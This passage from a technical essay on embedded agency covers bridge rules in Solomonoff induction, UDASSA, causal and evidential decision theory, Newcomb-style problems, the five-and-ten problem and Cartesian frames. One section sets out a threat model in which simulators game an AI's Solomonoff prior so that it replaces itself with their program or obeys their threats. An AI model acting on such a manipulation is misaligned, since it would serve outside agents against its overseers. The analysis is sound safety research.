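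$$\text{Length}(q_G)-\text{Length}(q_H)>\text{Length}(s_H)-\text{Length}(s_G).$$

Neither the geocentric nor the heliocentric model was perfect. When a theory gets some of the data wrong, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections to its total. The geocentric model needs a longer table, which he thinks makes the heliocentric model clearly superior.

### Bridges that do too much or too little

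Bensinger's apricot universe, where each atom of a single fruit has its own bridge to some experience, needs a long description once the bridge is included. An apricot is much easier to describe than a cosmos, so the physics takes fewer bits. But nothing that happens in the fruit corresponds to what the agent perceives, so the bridge has to list the percepts one by one. If the agent has received a million bits, the list may take about a million bits. A hypothesis that reproduces the same percepts with 20,000 bits of physics and bridge would then be about 980,000 bits shorter. The list also ends at the present, so it doesn't predict any future percepts.

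A more elaborate bridge could compute the percepts from its own laws. The percepts would then not depend on the fruit, so the agent could save bits by leaving it out.

Hutter gives a similar example, which he calls a theory of nothing. A very short program can write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another in an endless string. The string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe. To use it for prediction, one has to know where that record is in the string. The record, read as a binary number, is its own position in the list, so the address is as long as the record itself.

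A program that runs every computable universe can be shorter than a theory of one universe, but to predict anything with it, one must also specify which universe one lives in. This amounts to writing down that universe's own program, so the total length is that of an ordinary theory plus a constant.

At the other extreme, the world consists of the agent's sensations, so the bridge adds almost no complexity. The law then has to govern sensations directly. A robot that walks around a table receives a different picture at every step, and a law about pictures has to reproduce the geometry of tables and lenses without referring to either.

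But total length alone does not rule this out. As with Cai's hypotheses, a programmer can combine any physics and bridge into one program that outputs only percepts. If a theorist calls that output "the world", the bridge is trivial, and the total has grown by no more than a constant. Counting bits therefore measures the length of the whole hypothesis but doesn't determine where the physics ends and the bridge begins. One reason to keep them separate is that other observers can use the same physics with different bridges.

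*Law without law* (2017) starts from observations and does not assume an objective world. Its single postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts an observer's future observations. It then derives that, in the long run, observers will seem to live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. On this approach, physics is a statistical regularity in the observations, so there is no need to locate the observer within it.

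### Does Solomonoff induction already contain bridges?

Bensinger disagreed with the commenters who expected a bridge to emerge by itself inside AIXI's short programs. He replied that such a program still produces only a stream of percepts. In his view, AIXI can consider every way the world could be, but not every way it could itself be located in it. One of its programs might simulate a scientist who knows she is made of atoms, but nothing in the program would represent AIXI as the one doing the reasoning.

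He also gave a less absolute version of the objection. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that model AIXI itself accurately, and these could in effect guide it to behave like a physical object, but he doubted that they would get a reasonable prior probability. For every program that treated AIXI's machine as ordinary matter, he expected there to be a simpler one that matched its account of the past and then made unphysical predictions.

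One commenter had the opposite intuition, that a program that applies the laws of physics everywhere except at AIXI's own hardware takes extra bits to single out that hardware. Another commenter pointed out that any program with any weight already singles out the hardware, since it has to read the percepts there. The first replied that it is true, and learnable, that the percepts come from this machine, but false that the laws of nature treat the machine differently.

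An example from Vanessa Kosoy helps to estimate how many bits the exception adds to a hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Daniel Filan, she imagines that someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, turning every pixel black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would dismiss this because the law would have to pick out one camera from all the matter in the universe. But the AI's hypotheses already include a bridge that locates the camera, so specifying "all pixels black" takes only a few more bits. If it takes ten, the prior odds against the hypothesis are only 1,024 to 1. Evidence from before the towel can't change those odds, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

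The commenter therefore seems right that the exception makes a program longer, at least when it is added to otherwise ordinary physics. But it may add only a few bits, whereas a physicist would have counted all the bits needed to describe the camera in full. A weaker form of Bensinger's worry therefore remains, which is that the prior may penalise exceptions at the agent's own hardware much too lightly.

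### The price of an address

Part of any bridge is an address, which specifies where in the world the agent is. Picking one item out of $N$ with labels of equal length takes $\log_2 N$ bits. For one of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, that is

$$\log_2 10^{80}=80\times 3.32\approx 266\text{ bits}.$$

Hutter gets a lower figure for a person by using the structure of the universe. He estimates that about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed. If they are numbered in order of creation, 75 bits are enough to specify the Sun. Specifying the Earth among eight planets takes another 3 bits, and specifying one person among seven billion takes 33 more, for a total of 111 bits.

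Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and he conjectures that the shortest such program may be only a tenth as long. The person's address would add less than one percent even to a 16,000-bit program. When astronomers moved the Earth away from the centre of their model of the solar system, they added 3 bits to the address, but the total description still became shorter if the law became much simpler.

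These figures omit the code needed to identify the objects being listed. A program must be able to recognise a star among particles before it can sort stars by age, and "person" is harder to define than "star". Hutter says that one could instead give the observer's coordinates in space and time, which takes more bits but still very few. His conclusion that locating an observer takes few bits compared with specifying the physics probably holds for either method, though 111 bits is a lower bound for the method that uses sorted lists.

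### Weighting observers by their addresses

If addresses have a length, a simplicity prior applies to them too and gives some observers more weight than others. The theory UDASSA is built on this idea. According to the *UDASSA* page on Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

The name UDASSA combines two ideas, which Hal Finney explains in *Summary of UDASSA*. The universal distribution (UD) extends the Solomonoff prior from an agent's percepts to every pattern of information. Under the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), people should regard their present observer-moment, a slice of experience too short to contain any perceptible change, as a random draw from all observer-moments. In UDASSA, observer-moments with more weight are more likely to be drawn.

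Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from programs in two parts. The first part computes a universe in which observers evolve, and the second selects one of those observers. He argues that each part can be small compared with a program with one observer hard-wired into it.

Two observers in the same universe share the first part, so their relative weight depends on the second, the address. Suppose two people in distant places have exactly the same experiences, and one has an address 5 bits shorter than the other's. UDASSA then gives odds of $2^5$, or 32 to 1, that someone with those experiences is the person with the shorter address.

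The uneven weights are useful in infinite universes, where infinitely many copies can't have equal positive probabilities because the sum would be infinite. The copies' addresses have to get longer and longer, and weights that shrink with length can have a finite sum. But for two people, the odds look hard to justify. Neither can perceive the length of an address, and if both bet at 32 to 1 that theirs is shorter, one is certain to lose.

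Finney acknowledges that his theory, taken literally, seems to allow that one might turn out to be a table or the number 3, so he restricts attention to objects similar to us in nature and complexity. He also leaves open whether a person is first one information object and then another. This gap is serious for an agent that needs the probability of its next percept, because a weight for each moment doesn't determine which moment follows which.

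Dai gave up the theory. In two messages from 2007, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he criticizes both halves of it. To argue against ASSA, he imagines a mad scientist who has uploaded a person into a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 identical, deterministic copies of the upload. The upload must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for the person's family.

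With 91 copies in the case of a 0 and one copy otherwise, the assumption gives a 0 the probability

$$\frac{0.1\times 91}{0.1\times 91+0.9\times 1}=0.91.$$

Yet "not 0" wins in nine cases out of ten, and Dai would give that answer because the number of copies does not affect what the family receives. He concludes that decisions should depend on the weights of the outcomes they affect. Those weights can be subjective, expressing how much a person cares about each outcome, so nobody needs an objective measure over observers.

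He objects to UD because there are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own distribution, and no known reason to prefer one of them. He also sees no guarantee that everything that exists is computable. He worried that programmers would build UDASSA into an AI, which could then never accept an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever it observed.

One commenter on the repost thought 0.91 could still be the right probability, as long as one remembers that the family gets paid once per universe and not once per copy. Another doubted the number, because specifying one clone out of 90 takes $\log_2 90\approx 6.5$ extra bits, which divides each clone's weight by 90 and returns the chance of a 0 to about 0.1. But Finney holds that even exact copies add weight.

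The answer depends on how the shortest programs locate an observer. If they use coordinates in space and time, a lone upload needs coordinates about as long as any clone's, and copying multiplies the total weight. If they search for a pattern and then specify which occurrence to pick, the lone upload saves the 6.5 bits, and copying only divides the weight among the copies. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so UDASSA does not clearly settle the thought experiment that led Dai to reject it. His practical point holds either way, because the family benefits in the same nine cases out of ten.

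### Simulators with a cheaper bridge

A bridge also has to translate the physical state at the address into percepts. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits leaves out this translation. Kosoy thinks it adds most of the complexity, and she calls the translation from quantum fields to what a camera or an eye will register "monstrous". She asks why a preference for simple hypotheses should work at all if the complete hypothesis is so complex.

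Part of the answer is that only differences in length matter. If every serious hypothesis needs the same long bridge, its length doesn't affect their relative odds. Kosoy worries that a hypothesis with a much shorter bridge could compete, a concern she credits to Christiano.

Another universe with fairly simple laws could have inhabitants who want influence over ours. If they knew that someone here was building a powerful AI that reasons with a Solomonoff-style prior, they could simulate the AI's inputs and write them into some easily described physical quantity of their own universe, such as electron spins. The AI would then have two explanations of its percepts. The first is that it is in our universe, which requires a long and arbitrary-looking bridge from physics to camera pixels. The second is that its percepts are the output of the simulation, which requires only a short bridge. If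 the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, the prior favours it by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

The simulators then control what the AI expects. As long as they reproduce its real percepts, the evidence never counts against them. They can make a false prediction whenever they choose, for example that a disaster will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed. The AI would soon discover that the prediction was false, but by then it has replaced itself. Filan describes a variant in which the simulators threaten something terrible if the AI ever departs from a prescribed policy. The AI obeys, so it never tests the threat.

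The learning guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor doesn't exclude this, because it limits only the total loss from errors. If the true hypothesis is 20,000 bits long and each confident mistake adds 10 bits of loss, the guarantee allows up to 2,000 such mistakes. It doesn't limit when they happen or how much damage each one does.

The simulators' hypothesis also needs bits to specify the simulators' universe, the place where they write their output, and their choice of this AI as the target. If they divided their effort evenly among $2^{100}$ possible targets, picking out the right one would use up all the bits the hypothesis saves. Kosoy answers that attackers wouldn't choose at random, but would look for an AI that is about to become powerful. Under the ordinary hypothesis, it is a bare fact that the AI is this agent rather than another agent or a clump of dust, so specifying it takes extra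 bits.

Both sides of this comparison are guesses, since no one can calculate the lengths. But the argument shows that an agent with a perfectly accurate physical theory might still give that theory little weight because of the bridge rule it requires. Kosoy takes this as a reason to prefer infra-Bayesian physicalism, which needs no bridge rule. She adds that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalist hypotheses on their own.

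### The bridge as a theory of consciousness

The November 2025 forum post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction) reconstructs an argument from a talk by the writer cube_flipper. Computationalists believe that experience depends only on which computations a system performs, so a perfect simulation of a brain would feel whatever the brain feels. The physicalists in this debate identify experience with a fairly simple physical quantity, perhaps the brain's electromagnetic field.

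The argument is based on how many bits it takes to specify each side's bridge. A physicalist's bridge only has to read the field at the right place. A computationalist's bridge starts from the same physics but has to recover a computation from it, decoding voltages into gates, gates into instructions and instructions into programs, through as many levels as the system has. Computationalists say these levels make no difference to experience, yet the bridge seems to need bits for each one. If both bridges fit the evidence equally well, and if the best bridge is also the best theory of consciousness, then anyone who trusts a simplicity prior should be a physicalist.

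The poster leans towards computationalism and suspects that there is a short, general definition of when a physical system performs a given computation, which would cover all the levels at once. But the poster knows of no accepted definition, and admits that even a short one might leave the computationalist's bridge longer, because it would still take physics as its input.

One reader raised the case of a person who keeps moving to new kinds of hardware while running the same program. A physicalist's bridge would need another clause for each kind, and a computationalist's would not. The poster sympathised but noted that a physicalist would expect the person's experience to change with the hardware, or would say that the person was mistaken in reporting no change. Another reader argued that if experience follows necessarily from physics, a bridge adds nothing to the program and should carry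 no complexity penalty. That argument seems to conflate extra laws with extra instructions. Even if experience requires no further law, a program that outputs one observer's percepts still has to contain instructions for selecting them.

A reader raised the most damaging question by asking what the data are. If the record of experience includes every quantum fluctuation in the brain, a computationalist has to account for thermal noise, which isn't part of a theory of consciousness. If it includes only what the brain computes, it may leave out details of the field that a physicalist considers part of the experience. The two sides would therefore give the inductor different strings to predict, and comparing program lengths makes sense only when the string is the same.

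An artificial agent of the usual formal kind has an undisputed string of percepts, the symbols that arrive at its input. The bridge has to reach only those symbols, perhaps by reading a voltage as a 1 or a 0, and can skip the levels of software above them. The length of that bridge is evidence about how to predict the agent's input. Treating it as evidence about what, if anything, the agent feels would require a separate argument.

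## Treating the agent's actions as free choices

A physical law already determines what an agent will do, or at least how likely each action is, but an environment $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ has to be defined for every action. In the four-cell ring, the writing map handled this by overwriting cell 3. Anyone who applies the separated model to a physical agent has to override the law somewhere, and the place they choose can affect what the agent does.

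### Cutting the law at the output

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the usual method with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A hidden state $s$ influences both the action and the percept, and the action also influences the percept:

$$P(s,a,e)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

The factor $P(a\mid s)$ describes how the agent's choice depends on the state of the world, including facts about the agent that it doesn't know. To evaluate an action, one deletes this factor and sets $a$ by hand:

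$$P(e\mid \mathtt{do}(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

This removes every arrow pointing into the action and keeps every arrow pointing from the action to other variables. The result is a probability of each percept for each action, as the separated model requires. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities.

Evidential decision theory makes no cut. It conditions on the action as it would on any other fact, so the hidden state gets the probability $P(s\mid a)$ instead of $P(s)$:

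$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

The two theories disagree about the toxoplasmosis problem, in which a parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that one person in five is infected, and that infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.5. Then the probability of infection is about 0.31 for people who pet the kitten and 0.05 for people who don't. If petting has a utility of 1 and infection has a utility of −10, an evidential agent expects about −2.1 from petting and −0.5 from refraining, so it refrains. After the cut, the probability of infection is 0.2 either way. A causal agent therefore expects −1 from petting and −2 from refraining, so it pets the kitten. Petting doesn't cause infection, so the cut seems to give the right answer here.

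The cut depends on the causal graph, because the $\mathtt{do}$-operator has no meaning until someone has specified the variables and the arrows between them. Everitt and colleagues also require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, because the agent couldn't condition on an action it had ruled out. They acknowledge that this conflicts with their assumption that the agent's policy is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter study a more thorough alternative, in which the agent learns to predict its actions by the same rules as its percepts.

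### Newcomb's problem

In a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing.

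Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to make either choice. An evidential agent expects \$900,000 from one-boxing and \$101,000 from two-boxing. A causal agent treats the prediction as independent of its choice, so it assigns probability 0.5 to the opaque box being full either way. It expects \$500,000 from one-boxing and \$501,000 from two-boxing. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

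With these prizes, an evidential agent one-boxes even if the predictor is much less accurate than this, as long as its accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues therefore think problems of this form are common. Employers try to predict whether an applicant is trustworthy, and somebody with access to an AI's source code may be able to predict its behavior far more accurately than employers can predict an applicant's.

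Accuracy alone doesn't settle what an evidential agent should do, however. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor that has all of the agent's data and perhaps more. From these data it calculates a probability $\omega$ that the agent will one-box, and it then fills the opaque box with probability $\omega$. Let $m$ be the agent's own probability of one-boxing, which is its expectation of $\omega$. A short application of Bayes' rule gives

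$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one-box})-P(\text{full}\mid\text{two-box})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\omega)}{m(1-m)}.$$

If the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, the agent can work out $\omega$ exactly. The variance is then zero, so its choice is no evidence about the box, and the agent should two-box. If the predictor knows the choice for certain, $\omega$ is 0 or 1, the difference is 1, and the agent should one-box. Between these extremes, suppose that $m=0.5$. If $\omega$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the difference is 0.04, which is worth \$40,000. That is more than the \$1,000 the agent gives up by one-boxing, so it one-boxes. If $\omega$ is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, the difference is worth only \$400, so the agent two-boxes.

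The separated model can represent either answer to the opaque problem. One environment pays the million with probability 0.9 after one-boxing and 0.1 after two-boxing, and another pays it with probability 0.5 after either choice. The predictor fills the box before the agent acts, but the agent has no percept of the contents until it has chosen. A program for the first environment can therefore wait for the action and then set the contents, so the action doesn't have to change the past. An agent that played many times and tried both choices would collect evidence for such a program. The formalism fails in this case because it doesn't determine which environment is right for an agent that has to choose before it has this evidence.

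### When the agent can see into the box

In another version, both boxes are transparent. The agent enters the room ($a_1$), sees whether the large box is full ($e_1$), and then takes one box or both ($a_2$). The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box upon seeing it full. Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent's policy does so, and suppose the predictor knows $p$ and fills the box with that probability. Then

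$$P(e_1=\text{full})=p=\pi(\text{one-box}\mid\text{full}).$$

No environment $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ can have this property, because the probability of $e_1$ would have to depend on the policy. Allowing percepts to depend on later actions wouldn't help. An empty box is empty because of what the agent would have done if the box had been full, and that action isn't in the actual history.

The agent's expected winnings show what goes wrong. If it takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, it wins on average

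$$p\,[\,1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)\,]+1{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,p-1{,}000\,p^2$$

dollars. That is \$1,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes and \$1,000,000 for one that always leaves the small box. A separated agent instead treats the probability of a full box as a fixed number $q$ and expects

$$q\,[\,1{,}001{,}000-1{,}000\,p\,]+1{,}000\,(1-q).$$

This falls as $p$ rises, whatever $q$ is, so the separated agent plans to take both boxes and finds the large one empty. Its model may even predict correctly that the box will be empty. The model is wrong about what the agent would have found under a different policy, and the agent will never see evidence of that error while it keeps its present policy.

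Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can manipulate such an agent by choosing which prediction to announce from those the agent would then make true. An agent that always does the opposite of what it hears makes an accurate announcement impossible. So the agent also has some control through its whole pattern of responses, but only if it can evaluate that pattern.

They also give an example with no uncanny predictor. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at reasoning about her. If Alice shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her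 average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. What Bob says about a high card depends on what Alice would have done with a low one, so the game has the same structure as the transparent boxes. Updateless decision theory handles both by having an agent follow the policy that would have seemed best before it saw anything.

### Copies of the agent

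An agent may have copies, either because a predictor runs one or because a large world happens to contain them. Suppose two machines run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, and each must cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a theorist treats only the first machine's output as a free choice, the second machine's choice stays fixed while the first one's varies. Defecting then scores 2 more if the second machine cooperates and 1 more if it defects. Both machines reason this way, so both defect and get 1. But the reasoning relied on outcomes in which the machines act differently, and those could never have occurred.

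The alternative is to cut at both outputs and set both actions to the same value, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. That seems right for exact copies. For an approximate copy, Demski and Garrabrant report the idea that the agent's control should fall sharply as similarity decreases, but they know of no account of how this would work.

To cut the law that determines an agent's actions in the right places, one must first find the agent's instances in the world. In the forum post *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory*, Oesterheld argues that both evidential and causal decision theory depend on finding these instances. In his example One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button creates 1 unit of value and the second agent's creates −50. You know that the first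 agent is an instance of you. If the second is too, you might be the second agent, and you shouldn't press. If it isn't, a causal agent presses, but an evidential agent still refrains if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

The evidential agent can't always avoid the question of who it is, even though it seems to in that example. One Button Per World is the same except that the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. If the agent in the second world doesn't count as an instance of you, the fact that you exist rules that world out, and pressing is safe on either theory. If it does count, neither theory recommends pressing, which would be worth $0.5\times1-0.5\times50=-24.5$ if the two worlds were equally likely.

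Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective fact about which physical processes run a given algorithm. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list for every input but work quite differently inside, so comparing outputs isn't enough. To avoid the question, he considers adding a fictional, non-physical copy of the agent to every world model. The agent then pretends to be this copy and reasons about the world through the correlations between the copy's choice and physical events. A serious drawback is that the agent never learns anything from its own existence, so it refuses to press the button in One Button Per World even when the second world obviously contains nobody like it. The approach also doesn't help a causal agent, since a fictional copy has no effects. A commenter on the post replied that updateless decision theory already contained this approach in a simpler form.

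### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows too much about itself can be unable to evaluate its options, even when no predictor or copy is involved. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money chooses between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the \$10, then the expected value of taking the \$5 is conditional on an event of probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability gives $0/0$.

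An agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its own actions can reliably take the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes, a 5 or a 10. The agent searches for a proof that "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", for some $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although one would expect it to find none.

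The proof relies on Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. If a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. A long enough search will find the proof, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
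2. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. Hence, if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent's own logic can carry out these steps, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$.

The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5. It has made no logical mistake, and thinking longer would not change its mind. The claim that taking the \$10 would pay nothing is true only because the agent never takes it.

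The program is slightly rigged, since it takes the \$5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. A fairer program would look for any proof about what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action according to that proof. In this simple universe, that program takes the \$10. But in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

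In practice an agent can't be certain of its choice, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty avoids the division by zero but doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did, so it keeps going left. This is poor reasoning if the agent has no other reason to go left.

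An agent could instead force itself to try every action now and then, at moments it can't predict, and learn what happens. This works in many cases, but it shows only the results of acting at random. For example, an applicant for a security guard job may find that a single unpredictable theft goes unpunished, but an interviewer who can read character would never hire a habitual thief.

The five-and-ten problem is trivial from outside. Anyone who separates the agent from the universe can set the action to 10, leave the universe's program unchanged, and get 10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this setup already divides the world into an agent and the rest, with a hole where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of what solving the problem requires. Their concern is that nobody can write down a general account of how people make the choice so easily. They don't expect intelligent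 machines to take the \$5.

### A problem that no Bayesian chooser can solve

Hoang proves that uncertainty about one's own choice isn't always enough. He divides an agent into Emma, who forms beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Dan, who acts. Emma gives every possible decision a positive probability, so she can always calculate the expected reward conditional on each one. A decision is counterfactually bad if she expects more reward from another.

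Dan must choose one of $n$ boxes. A predictor has Emma's data and knows her prior, so it can compute her probability for each choice. It puts a reward of 1 into the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$ and nothing into the others. Such a box must exist, since $n$ probabilities all above $1/n$ would add up to more than 1. With four boxes and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the reward goes into the third.

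Emma knows how the predictor works, so she knows that the reward is in the third box, but she assigns probability 0.8 to Dan choosing a different one. In general, she expects a bad decision with probability at least $1-1/n$. It would not help if Dan always took her advice, because Emma would know that he did. Her probability for the third box would then rise above one quarter, and the predictor would have put the reward somewhere else. Hoang concludes that choosing the option with the best conditional expectation is a property that decision algorithms can have in many problems, but that no algorithm has in all of them.

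The theorem sets a severe standard that even an optimal policy can fail. If Emma's probabilities are accurate, no agent can win more often than one time in $n$, and an agent that chooses a box at random wins exactly that often. Random choice is therefore as good as any other policy. It fails the standard only because the standard compares single options while holding the policy fixed.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is separate from its environment. The environment receives AIXI's actions as input but not its policy, so the expected reward from an action $X$ does not depend on the probability that AIXI chooses $X$. The predictor with the $n$ boxes is not an environment in this sense. Hoang thinks this restriction on environments makes AIXI unrealistic, because something else in the world could analyse an embedded agent and exploit what it found.

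### How an agent could recognise its own options

All these methods begin with a list of actions that someone has supplied. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) tries to derive the list from the agent's own beliefs and values. His agents are ideal reasoners, so he sets aside the problem of an agent that is too small for its world. He studies only how an agent can see itself both as part of nature and as making choices.

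He tests theories against two requirements. The agent's model must cover everything the agent reasons about, including itself ("richness"), and nothing it considers impossible ("austerity"). Leonard Savage's theory, the standard one in economics, defines an act as a function from states of the world to consequences. It violates richness because the agent has no beliefs about its own acts, and austerity because the agent must rank every such function, including those it considers impossible. Ten states and ten consequences give ten billion acts, and in a larger problem one act might bring nuclear war if it rains and peace if it doesn't.

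Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework does better because it treats "I carry an umbrella" as a proposition like "it rains", with a probability and a desirability, and doesn't require anyone to rank imaginary causal connections between rain and war. The forum post *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* recommends this framework as a starting point for a theory of embedded agents. The framework's drawback is that the theorist still has to say from outside which propositions the agent can make true.

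Herrmann proposes a test for this, called desirability tracking. An agent takes itself to control a matter if its probabilities for the alternatives follow their desirability as it learns more. His example is the titan Hyperion, who is deciding whether to fight Apollo and thinks it worthwhile only if Apollo's sister Artemis stays away. Suppose Hyperion gives a 40% probability to Artemis joining in. His probability of fighting would be 10% if he learned that she would join in, and 90% if he learned that she wouldn't, so his current probability of fighting is $0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.9=0.58$. This probability rises and falls with the appeal of fighting, but his probability of a storm doesn't follow its appeal in this way, because learning that a storm would help him gives him no reason to expect one.

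The test doesn't require physics to allow free will. In any single possible world, Hyperion either fights or doesn't, and he has no alternatives. Control appears only in the pattern of his uncertainty across worlds. Herrmann compares this to the view of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that the chance in a coin toss lies in people's beliefs about the coin, not in the coin itself.

He leaves open whether passing the test is enough for control. If a child's parents always buy whichever toy it would enjoy most, the probabilities the child assigns to getting each toy will follow the toys' desirability, though the child may have no say in the choice. The test also doesn't determine what would happen under each option, so it can't replace the cut. But it does offer a reason, based on the agent's own beliefs, for cutting at one variable rather than another.

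### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from the agent's options. A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world $a\cdot e$ in $W$ to each pair $(a, e)$. Mathematicians call such objects Chu spaces. A finite frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

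The simplest example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has an agent that either carries an umbrella or doesn't, without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | carries it in the rain | carries it in the sun |
| No umbrella | goes without in the rain | goes without in the sun |

The definitions of what an agent can do refer to sets of worlds, which stand for facts such as "it rains".

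- The agent can *ensure* a fact if the fact holds in every world of some row. It can ensure that it carries an umbrella, by choosing the top row.
- It can *prevent* a fact if the fact fails in every world of some row. It can prevent itself from carrying an umbrella, by choosing the bottom row.
- It *controls* a fact that it can both ensure and prevent. Here it controls whether it carries an umbrella and nothing else, since neither row settles the weather.
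- It can *observe* a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on it. For any two rows, there has to be a row that matches one of them where the fact holds and the other where it doesn't.

The agent in this frame can't observe the rain, because there is no row for carrying an umbrella only when it rains. If the agent could look out of the window, the frame would have more rows over the same four worlds.

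| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | carries it in the rain | carries it in the sun |
| Never carry | goes without in the rain | goes without in the sun |
| Carry only in rain | carries it in the rain | goes without in the sun |
| Carry only in sun | goes without in the rain | carries it in the sun |

The agent can now observe the rain. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, by choosing between the last two rows. Nothing in the frame makes carrying an umbrella a more basic action than matching the weather. Similarly, a theorist doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, because the speaker can ensure facts about both.

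An agent can never observe a fact that it controls, as long as there is at least one possible environment. If it could, it would have the option of preventing the fact whenever it holds and ensuring it whenever it doesn't. No world is consistent with that option. An agent that defies an announced prediction creates the same contradiction.

Frames can also represent an agent that might not exist. If a third column represents a meteor striking before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls whether it carries an umbrella, because in that column it doesn't exist to carry one or go without. It can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, it carries one.

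Garrabrant and colleagues mention Newcomb's problem as an ordinary decision table, with one-boxing and two-boxing as the rows and the contents of the opaque box as the columns. In that frame the agent doesn't control the contents, and two-boxing pays more in each column. But another frame over the same worlds has a perfect predictor as its only column.

| | Full | Empty | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
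| One-box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$1,000,000 |
| Two-box | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The "Full" and "Empty" columns form the ordinary frame, and the last column alone forms the alternative. In the alternative frame, the agent can ensure that the box is full by one-boxing and prevent this by two-boxing. Because it controls the contents, it can't observe them, by the theorem above, even if the box is made of glass. The theory of Cartesian frames describes both tables accurately but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

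Garrabrant and colleagues take an agent's ability to choose freely from a set of acts as their most fundamental building block. They study how such sets combine and change with the level of description, but they don't derive the sets from anything. A deterministic law with a single starting state produces a single history, which gives a table with one row and one column. To add a second row, someone has to decide which departures from that history count as things the agent could have done.

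A theorist might avoid violating the universe's law by varying the starting state. This gives a proper frame in which the rows are the possible starting states of the agent's part of the world, the columns are the starting states of the rest, and the law determines the history for each pair. But the theorist still has to decide which part of the world is the agent's. The frame also pairs every possible agent with every possible state of its surroundings, including those in which a predictor holds an accurate scan of a different agent. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its scan before the starting time, its prediction is the same in every row, so the agent takes both boxes.

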